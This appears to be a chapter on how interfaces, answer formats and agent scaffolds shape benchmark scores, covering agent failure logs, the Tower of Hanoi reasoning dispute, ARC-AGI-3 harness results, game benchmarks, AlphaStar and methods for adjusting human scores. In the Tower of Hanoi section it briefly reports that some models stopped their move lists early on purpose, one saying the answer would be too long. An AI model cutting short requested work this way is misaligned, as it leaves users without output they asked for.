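A log of every action can show whether an agent failed because of its plan or the interface, although someone has to decide how to classify each failure. Guan and colleagues used fixed rules to sort 8,864 failed attempts by five models. They also had a language model read and classify 2,752 failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows the percentage of failures in each category. A dash means the language model's scheme did not include that category.

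| Reason for failure | Fixed rules, five models | Language model, Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Couldn't set a slider or similar control accurately | 20.2 | – |
| Lost an open menu or selection | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| Didn't confirm the change | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Chose the wrong element | 11.2 | 31.6 |
| Repeated actions without progress | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Didn't know how the control worked | 9.6 | 24.1 |
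| Failed to drag something | 4.3 | – |
| Entered the wrong value | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Other or unclear | 8.4 | 0.3 |

Entering the wrong value, the category closest to misunderstanding the task, accounts for only 3 or 4 percent of failures in each column. The other percentages are much less certain. The fixed rules started from the type of control, so they were likely to count a failed task with a slider as a slider error. The two columns also cover different sets of models. Because the tasks needed very little planning, the logs can't show how often agents choose the wrong plan in longer work.

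An invalid action doesn't necessarily make an agent fail the task. Wang and colleagues wrote a guide to their interface and gave it to GPT-5.4. The share of its desktop tool calls rejected for malformed arguments fell from 17.4 to 1.4 percent with the guide, but its score rose only from 64.0 to 65.6 percent. If every rejection had ended the task, the chance of getting through ten calls would have risen from 15 to 87 percent.

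GPT-5.4 evidently recovered from most of its syntax errors, though doing so took extra steps. The guide reduced the number of steps by 15 percent, but it also contained advice on using the tools efficiently. Counting invalid actions can therefore greatly overestimate how much an awkward format lowers a score, especially when the agent gets clear error messages and has plenty of steps left.

A plain score also doesn't show which failures came from running out of time. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex timed out on 20.7 percent of attempts in a scaffold called Terminus 2 and 12.1 percent in another called SageAgent. Claude Opus 4.6 timed out on 18.2 percent in Terminus 2 and 7.9 percent in Meta-Harness. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with more time, but others may already have been hopeless.

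### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The form a model's answer must take can affect its score even when the task involves no screen or tools. In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles to test models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The study set off a dispute about whether it had measured reasoning or the ability to write out a very long answer.

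One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player has to move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it:

moves for n disks = 2 × (moves for n − 1 disks) + 1 = 2^n − 1

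The models had to list every move in order, giving the disk, its starting peg and its destination. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of that list, but the method stays the same. The table uses an estimate of 10 tokens per move and shows the chance of a perfect list if every move is equally likely to be right, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
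| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of puzzles with eight disks and practically none with nine. Near that size, models also started to reason for less time, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

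*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiment had treated limits on output as failures of reasoning. The moves needed for 13 or more disks do not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models also stopped early on purpose, and one wrote that it would not continue because the answer would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did very well using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

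Another criticism concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted those cases as failures by the models. They have since dropped them from their paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that models were already failing with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves.

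Their reply about output length is convincing for puzzles of moderate size. A list for eight disks takes up about 4 percent of the 64,000-token limit, and models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. With ten disks, the first mistake usually came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the models reached the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much room they had. That could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

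However, an early mistake doesn't show that the model failed to understand the puzzle. If a model had a constant 1 percent chance of error per move, its first mistake would come around move 100 on average, regardless of the length of the full list. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for only the first part of the solution to a ten-disk puzzle and varied the number of moves requested. The drop in accuracy matched a formula for the accumulation of small random errors. The researchers take this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

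A constant error rate doesn't fit the original results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks. If that means it was right 95 percent of the time, the same error rate per move would make it right about 66 percent of the time with eight disks. But from eight disks upwards, nearly all the solutions it tried while reasoning were wrong. The error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew, perhaps because more disks are harder to keep track of. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested nine kinds of puzzle, similarly attributes the collapse to limits on keeping track of the state.

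In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid output limits by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks, and they conclude that output limits were only part of the explanation. But the model still had to get the same total number of moves right, so small errors could have accumulated.

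Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than earlier models on the river-crossing puzzle. It solved versions with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The larger boat makes the puzzle much easier, as Shojaee and colleagues also point out. But Gemini reliably solved the smallest puzzles with a boat that held two, including, it seems, the three-pair version that earlier models had failed. Some of the original failures were therefore specific to those models.

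Critics and defenders also disagree about what a program would prove. Shojaee and colleagues say that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. They compare allowing a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Knowing a method and carrying it out are different for a language model. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two models got fewer than 1 percent of answers right when they could no longer run code but could still see a program that had just worked for them.

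Asking for the full list of moves is a fair test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure by itself without a mistake. It is a poor test of whether the model knows how to solve the puzzle, because a list with one wrong move in 255 scores the same as 255 random moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the work into single steps. That result shows that models can choose each move very reliably when a scaffold keeps the procedure organised, but not that a model could keep it organised alone.

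The collapse also predicted later models' abilities poorly. By November 2026, Kelly and colleagues could cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

The failures would be easier to interpret if models had to report more than a list of moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write down each move and the resulting position of the disks. If a model chooses the right move but records the wrong position, it has lost track of the state. If it records positions correctly but chooses a wrong move, it has failed to follow the strategy.

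## AI agents playing games

A model attempting the Tower of Hanoi gets the rules in its prompt, but many video games explain almost nothing. People can play them because they already know that keys open doors and spikes are dangerous. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players depend on such knowledge by removing it piece by piece.

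In their game, a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. All versions had the same underlying layout, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

| Version | Average minutes to finish |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
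| Screen rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| As for empty space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 |

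Reversing the arrow keys, a change only to the controls, added about a minute to players' times. Most changes to the pictures slowed players more. With recognisable objects, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. Other changes to the controls could slow players more than the reversal did, because a consistent reversal is fairly easy to learn. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity, randomly reassigned keys and no visual cues, and found it extremely hard to play even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

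To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error and starts with no knowledge of keys or ladders. The program needed about as many actions in the versions with plain blocks, decoys or confusing empty space as in the original. It needed nearly twice as many when similar things no longer looked alike, so visual difficulty may partly explain why people were slower in that version.

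The average of 20 minutes is probably too low, because many people gave up on that version, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for longer than 30 minutes.

These results show that players use knowledge from outside the game, but not how much that knowledge contributes to differences between players' scores. It matters most when only some test takers have it, as can happen when comparing people with an AI system, or two systems with different training. Conventions can also mislead players. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

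### Games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation that is designed to avoid conventions. Its games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green never means "go". The designers do assume that players understand objects, simple geometry and gravity, and that some things pursue goals. The games therefore still rely on the kind of knowledge whose removal hurt Dubey's players most, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating.

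Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so working out the controls is part of what the test measures. The designers kept the actions few and the games turn-based so that how fast a player can press keys wouldn't matter.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent takes to complete it:

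level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. Thinking between actions doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25 percent, for the game. The testers also stop an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so a blind search that needs more actions than that gets no credit for the level.

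ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished completely. The claim that people can solve all of the games therefore means that each game was solved by somebody, and a typical person would probably fail some. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, which makes 100 percent a demanding standard. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. However, testers played about nine games in a session, so they could learn what such games tend to be like.

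At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent, on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The other three models tested scored between 0.10 and 0.40 percent.

People see a coloured picture of the grid, but the models received it as text. ARC Prize argued that this format wasn't limiting the models' performance. With a scaffold developed at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, although it stayed at 0 on another. But the scaffold let the model write Python code to search and transform earlier frames, which may have helped it get around a problem with perception, so its success doesn't rule out such a problem. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees with ARC Prize and argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the benchmark.

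### Remembering between moves

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI examined the model's attempts to find out why. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes.

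The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the conversation could hold no more than 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could easily lose the first frames of a level before finishing it.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two changes. Retained reasoning kept the model's earlier thoughts available, and compaction summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI published only a combined result, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

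The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent that month, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But that score came from the non-public games, so OpenAI's 38.3 percent doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better.

ARC Prize has since reported results from two setups. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. By default, ARC Prize adds no tools for running code or searching the web.

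ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores for one model in both setups, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 36 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 60 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 81 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 62 |

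Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard setup but hardly any with the adapter. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier thoughts has to spend effort working out the game again before each move.

Retained reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the adapter still added 62 points with effort set to "none", when there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Access to a longer, summarised history may explain much of the gain. Oddly, the model did better in the standard setup with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which that setup kept. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so some of the difference could be luck.

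By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent with the adapter, according to verified ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72 percent for Fable without naming the setup. That score probably comes from an adapter, because the 99.95 percent listed for GPT-6 matches GPT-6's adapter run.

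If so, the setup changes which model comes first. Fable leads by about 9 points in the standard setup and trails by about 2 with adapters. The 2-point difference means little because both models score so close to the maximum with adapters, but Fable no longer has a clear lead.

Comparing scores from different setups can also exaggerate progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score in July was 7.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in September, a difference of 92 points. When both models used ARC Prize's minimal setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent, 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points came from moving Astra to the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly criticizes how OpenAI presented the 99.9 percent.

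### Which score answers the question

ARC Prize argues that the standard setup contains all the information a player needs, and that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The setup also lets buyers and researchers compare every company's models under the same conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a test that removes this access measures a configuration customers never use.

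ARC Prize says that the benchmark tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. It doesn't list keeping notes to make up for forgotten reasoning, and the people who set the baseline didn't have to do this. The adapter gives the model no rules or strategies for the games. The adapter score therefore seems the better measure of how efficiently a model learns an unfamiliar game, and much of the loss in the standard setup seems to come from difficulty irrelevant to that ability.

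The standard score is still useful for measuring how well a model works with a plain interface and its own notes. It also separates the leading models better than adapter scores do, now that their adapter scores are near 100 percent. But it can't show which model learns better, since one developer may have trained its model to write fuller notes. Adapter scores have a related weakness, because they compare the companies' memory systems as well as their models.

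With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. An awkward interface had hidden the model's ability to learn new games at least as efficiently as the people who set the baseline. ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success doesn't show that a model can handle open-ended problems.

### Scaffolds that supply a method

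Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a scaffold called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema, compared with its official score of 13.33 percent.

The researchers reran games on which the model had scored below 80 percent, this time with more reasoning, and kept the higher score. A second attempt can hardly account for a rise of 82 points, but it makes the result hard to compare fairly with a human baseline based on first attempts. Schema also gives the model instructions for investigating a game, and working out how to investigate is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure.

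ARC Prize also objects to scores on public games because people who have seen the games can design a scaffold around them, and a script that replays recorded human moves gets 100 percent without any intelligence. Public scores are also hard to compare with official ones. ARC Prize originally described the public games as easier than the others, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the set it uses for commercial models.

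Small changes to an agent's setup can raise its scores without giving it facts about a game. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction to encourage an agent to stop and report difficulties. A script then resumed the conversation and reminded the agent of its goal. Average ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort.

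A separate agent with procedures designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better. Rodionov closed roughly 34 to 60 percent of that gap by having the script restart a level after a loss instead of leaving the decision to the model, which already had the information it needed to restart correctly. The agent that stopped and reported difficulties also cost more to run, so part of its gain may come from extra computation.

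### Testing the interface separately

In ARC-AGI-3, discovering the controls is part of the task. Other game benchmarks are designed to measure how much difficulty the interface itself adds. lmgame-Bench, released in 2025, uses games such as *Tetris*, *Sokoban* and *Super Mario Bros.* and offers optional aids. A perception aid turns the screen into a written description, and a memory aid records earlier moves and the model's reflections on them.

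If a model improves greatly with the perception aid alone, reading the screen was probably a major obstacle. If it improves only with the memory aid, it was more likely losing track of the game. The distinction isn't perfect, because a good description of a *Sokoban* board may also make planning easier, for example by identifying blocked squares that a person would have to notice for themselves.

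VideoGameBench, also from 2025, gives models screenshots of commercial games from the 1990s and explains the controls and objectives. Three simple practice games test clicking, dragging and moving through a maze. If a model can't drag an object in the practice game, a tester has good reason to suspect that the controls caused its failure in a real game. Passing is less informative, because a model that can drag one object carefully may still be unable to do so hundreds of times during a battle.

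The paused version of the benchmark stops the game while the model thinks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the original tests, completed 0.48 percent of the ordinary benchmark and 1.6 percent of the paused one, so slow responses evidently weren't its only serious problem. These early scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but comparing the two versions is still a sensible way to keep response time from dominating a test of planning.

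In BALROG, a 2024 benchmark of games that include the dungeon game *NetHack*, models play from text descriptions alone or from text and pictures. GPT-4o's average progress fell from about 32 percent with text alone to about 23 percent with pictures added. The pictures seem to have interfered with its play, since extra information shouldn't hurt a player that can ignore it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's progress changed much less, so the effect of the format depended on the model, as it did with screenshots of web pages.

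### Playing Pokémon

Pokémon games take many hours and reward exploration, planning and remembering where one has been. They became a popular public test of AI agents in 2025, but the scaffolds differed widely. When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May, its scaffold gave it a map of the places it had explored and information read directly from the game's memory. The model could also call on specialised helpers to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had played *Pokémon Red* earlier in the year with less help and got stuck long before the end.

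These runs can't show which model was the better player, because Gemini had more help with navigation, a large part of the game, and its developer changed the scaffold during the run. The runs are useful mainly as case reports of where models got stuck and what kinds of help let them continue.

By 2026, strong models no longer needed data from the game's memory to finish a Pokémon game. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a "minimal, vision-only harness", according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the game from screenshots. Neither run was a controlled comparison with the earlier ones.

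OpenAI used its *FireRed* result to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score was misleading. Pokémon is one of the best-documented game series, which weakens the comparison. A model may know where to find a key item before it starts playing, which helps in the same way as recognising the key in Dubey's game. If the test is meant to measure how well a model learns a new game, that knowledge is a source of irrelevant easiness.

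OpenAI's example of *Slay the Spire 2* is better evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so a model could still benefit from knowledge of the original. ARC-AGI-3's designers try to avoid this by making each game unlike existing ones.

### AlphaStar's view of the map

An interface can also give an AI system abilities that its human opponents lack. In January 2019, DeepMind showed recordings of its AlphaStar system winning all ten games against two professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for enemy movements hidden by the game's fog. Its opponents saw only a small part of the map in detail and had to move a camera to look or act elsewhere.

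AlphaStar's view of the whole map mattered most when it attacked from several directions. It could direct soldiers on three sides of a battle without losing sight of any of them, while a person had to keep switching views. Its victories are good evidence that it can win at *StarCraft II* with the interface it had. They are weaker evidence that it plans better than a professional, because the whole-map view made the game easier in a way that had nothing to do with planning.

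DeepMind also trained a version that had to choose where to point a camera. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa who had lost all five of his earlier games to the whole-map version, beat this one in a live match. That single game doesn't establish how much the whole-map view had helped, because the camera version had trained for less time and Komincz had learned from his defeats. In DeepMind's internal tests, the two versions were about equally strong.

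Later in 2019, a version of AlphaStar with a camera-like view and tighter limits on its actions reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. AlphaStar could therefore play at that level without seeing the whole map, although further training had also improved it. It still selected units through a programming interface, so it never had to aim a mouse as its opponents did.

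## Ways to remove or adjust for interface effects

DeepMind replaced an interface that showed AlphaStar the whole map. Testers who can't replace an interface can teach people to use it, offer an alternative, or measure people's skill with it and adjust scores to account for it. Evaluators of AI agents mostly decide which scaffolds to use and what to report about them. These remedies are common, but researchers have seldom tested how well they work.

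### Practice, screening and choice

A short tutorial is the simplest remedy, but it is often not enough. The pupils in Math Online had one and still did slightly worse on computer. Many people with dementia gave up on the VR training game because of its gamepad, even after a tutorial. Longer experience seems to help more, since pupils taking PARCC online for a second time had a smaller score penalty, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to practise.

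A tutorial of fixed length also gives everyone the same amount of practice, although some people need much more than others. The tester could instead let each pupil continue until she has entered three fractions in a row correctly. The software should show her which fractions to enter, so that she doesn't also practice adding them. Even after this practice, she may forget to move the cursor when a hard question takes up most of her attention.

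The first round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, an international test of literacy and numeracy, began with a screening test of basic computer operations such as clicking and scrolling. People who failed it, or who had never used a computer, took the main test on paper, so that their scores wouldn't mostly reflect trouble using a computer. But people who barely passed the screening test may still have struggled with the computer version, and results from the two versions are comparable only if both are equally difficult. The survey's test of problem solving with technology had no paper version, so its results describe only the people who took it on computer.

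People in the survey could also ask for paper without trying the computer. A choice of format helps if people know which one suits them. The essay scores in Writing Online suggest that some pupils write better at a keyboard and others by hand, so they could benefit from choosing. However, in Math Online, pupils' own accounts of their computer experience were a poor guide to their scores, and their preferences may be no better. A trial could ask everyone which format they prefer and then assign formats at random. If people do better in the format they prefer, that would be a good reason to let them choose.

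### Adjusting for interface skill

A tester can also measure interface skill separately, as NAEP tried to do with its computer-skills score. The simplest use of this score is to flag people whose main scores may be too low. Adjusting the main score is riskier, because interface skill and the construct are often correlated for reasons unrelated to the interface.

Math Online shows how large the over-correction could be. Input speed correlated .54 with scores on the computer test, so adjusting for speed by regression would remove 29 percent of the variance in those scores. But after controlling for pupils' answers to questions on paper, speed accounted for only about 6 percent. Most of the variance removed would therefore be shared with a paper test of mathematics, and the adjusted scores would penalise pupils who were both quick with the controls and good at mathematics.

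### Dividing by performance in training

Sea Hero Quest, in which scores predict how well people find their way in real streets, adjusts by division. Walkowiak, Coutrot and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance*, describe the method in a study of 383,187 players. The first two levels teach the controls. On each test level, the game records the boat's position twice a second, and the researchers add up the distance travelled on the player's first attempt. They then calculate

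corrected distance = distance on the test level / (average distance on level 1 + average distance on level 2)

where the averages cover up to three attempts at each training level. To keep long levels from counting more than short ones, they convert the corrected distances on each level to SDs above or below the average player. They average the results over six test levels and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means better navigation.

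The adjustment can change which player ranks first. Suppose player A travels 600 units on a test level after a total of 200 in training, while player B travels 750 after a total of 300. The table compares their scores under four methods, assuming the shortest possible route on the test level is 500 units. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Method | Player A | Player B | Better player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
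| Distance on the test level | 600 | 750 | A |
| Divided by training distance | 3.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Minus any training distance over 200 | 600 | 650 | A |
| Percentage over the shortest route | 20 | 50 | A |

Division assumes that clumsy steering lengthens every journey by the same percentage. B travelled 50 percent further than A in training, so the formula allows B 50 percent more distance on the test. If clumsy steering instead adds a fixed distance, perhaps while the player gets the boat moving, subtraction is the right adjustment and A is still ahead. Researchers could test which assumption holds by having people steer toward a visible goal on a short course and a long one. If the gap between good and poor steerers doubles when the course length doubles, division is reasonable.

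The formula also assumes that training distance reflects only skill with the controls. B might have steered well but wandered off to look at the scenery, and the adjustment would reward B for the extra distance. Ordinary variation between attempts can also distort the ratio. If A had happened to travel 240 units in training instead of 200, A's ratio would have been 2.5, the same as B's. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, but only for players who repeated the training levels.

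Dividing test distance by training distance over-corrects if poor navigation lengthens both. For example, two people might steer equally well, but one gets lost easily. The better navigator travels 200 units in training and 600 on the test. The other hesitates and turns back a little even in training, and travels 240 and 720. Both have a ratio of 3.0, so the adjustment hides a real difference. In Coutrot and colleagues' study, training performance was almost unrelated to wayfinding in the street, but with only 49 people, the true correlation could be as high as about .34. The risk is greatest for conditions such as dementia, which can impair both steering and navigation.

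Yavuz, Gahnstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Shorter self-reported sleep duration is associated with worse virtual spatial navigation performance*, divided scores by level 1 scores alone to control for gaming experience. They also adjusted statistically for weekly hours of gaming and phone use. Adjusting for gaming can remove real differences in navigation skill, as in comparisons of men and women. It was sensible in a study of sleep because people who play late into the night may sleep less and navigate better, which could distort the relationship between sleep and navigation.

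The last row of the table uses a measure from *Learning the layout of different environments* (Topete, He and Hegarty, 2025): the extra distance travelled divided by the length of the shortest possible route. This makes short and long routes comparable but does not adjust for differences in control skill. Topete and colleagues acknowledge the concern that experience with video games may help people in desktop environments like theirs. Reporting both this measure and the ratio would show whether a study's conclusions depend on the adjustment.

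### Checking that two groups have equal control

Researchers sometimes use a game's training levels to check whether two groups handle the controls equally well, instead of adjusting each person's score. *Wayfinding and path integration deficits detected using a virtual reality mobile app* (Seton, Coutrot and colleagues, 2023) compared 10 people with traumatic brain injuries and 13 healthy people. The injured group travelled 37 percent further on the test levels. On the training levels, the injured group took an average of 23.65 seconds and the healthy group took 22.71, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.61). Seton and colleagues conclude that trouble with the interface is unlikely to explain the difference in wayfinding.

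But with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in control skill. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.8 seconds faster to 4.7 seconds slower for the injured group, so they could have been 20 percent slower with the controls. A study of this size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 5 seconds. Also, 15 of the 38 people recruited didn't complete the game, and some of them may have found the controls too hard.

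To show that control is equal, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference they would consider unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. If the limit were 2 seconds and times varied as much as they did here, they would need around 160 people for a good chance of showing this.

The controls probably still don't explain all of Seton and colleagues' result. The injured group took 46 percent longer on the test levels, more than twice the largest difference that the training interval allows. They also looked at the map for a median of 4 seconds, compared with 10 for the healthy group, which could easily have led them to get lost.

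### Choosing a scaffold

Evaluators can choose an AI agent's scaffold, though they can't give it a paper version of a task. They can run every model in the same scaffold, look for the best scaffold for each model, run each model in its developer's scaffold, or report results from several scaffolds together. The invented scores below are for North and South, models from two companies that each make a scaffold.

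| Model | Plain scaffold | North's scaffold | South's scaffold | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 64 | 62 | 51 | 59 |
| South | 54 | 48 | 69 | 57 |
| Average | 59 | 55 | 60 | 58 |

North wins by 10 points when both models use the plain scaffold, and by 2 when each model's score is averaged over all three scaffolds. South wins by 5 when each model uses its best scaffold, and by 7 when each uses its developer's scaffold.

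Something similar happens with real models. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models in up to five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task nine times. The table shows the percentage of attempts that two of the leading models passed.

| Policy | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
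| --- | --- | --- |
| Pi for both | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| Claude Code for both | 55.4 | 63.0 |
| Best of the five for each | 65.3 (Pi) | 65.3 (Hermes) |
| Developer's own | 64.7 (Codex) | 63.0 (Claude Code) |
| Average of the five | 62.5 | 61.9 |

Testing models in a common scaffold shows which one works best there, which is useful to a company that already uses that scaffold and needs to choose a model for it. If the goal is to compare the models themselves, a common scaffold can be unfair to a model that has learned to work in a different one. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less.

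Using the best scaffold for each model suits claims about what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a network. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers to match the elicitation that people misusing a model could realistically achieve. The resulting score is only a lower limit on ability, because a better scaffold may exist. It also depends on how much effort the evaluator put into finding a good scaffold. Starace notes that METR, in its original work on time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others.

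Choosing the highest of several scores also rewards luck. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, research and programming tasks. Judging by the published averages, using each model's best scaffold would raise scores by about 1 point over using OpenCode, the best scaffold overall, for every model. But when Yao and colleagues chose scaffolds by their scores on some tasks and measured the results on others, the gain in average scores disappeared (between −0.14 and +0.14 points).

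The share of tasks that earned full marks did rise by 2.5 to 2.7 points in the same kind of test. So matching scaffolds to models can help when partly finished work is of little use. The comparison also supports the International Network's advice to tune scaffolds on one set of questions and report scores on another.

Testing a model in its developer's own scaffold gives the best estimate of how well it will work for users of that product, but the model may score higher in another scaffold. In *ShellBench*, both Astra and Fable did slightly better in scaffolds from other developers. When each model is tested in its own developer's scaffold, it is also hard to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the scaffolds. For claims about the models themselves, evaluators should report the score from each scaffold as well as the average, because an average can hide changes in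 ranking between scaffolds.

### Estimating the shares of variance

With scores from several scaffolds, an evaluator can estimate how much of the variation comes from the models, the scaffolds and their interaction. In the invented table, the overall average is 58. North's average is 1 point above it and South's is 1 below. The scaffolds' averages are 1 above, 3 below and 2 above. The interaction is whatever these averages don't explain:

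interaction = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

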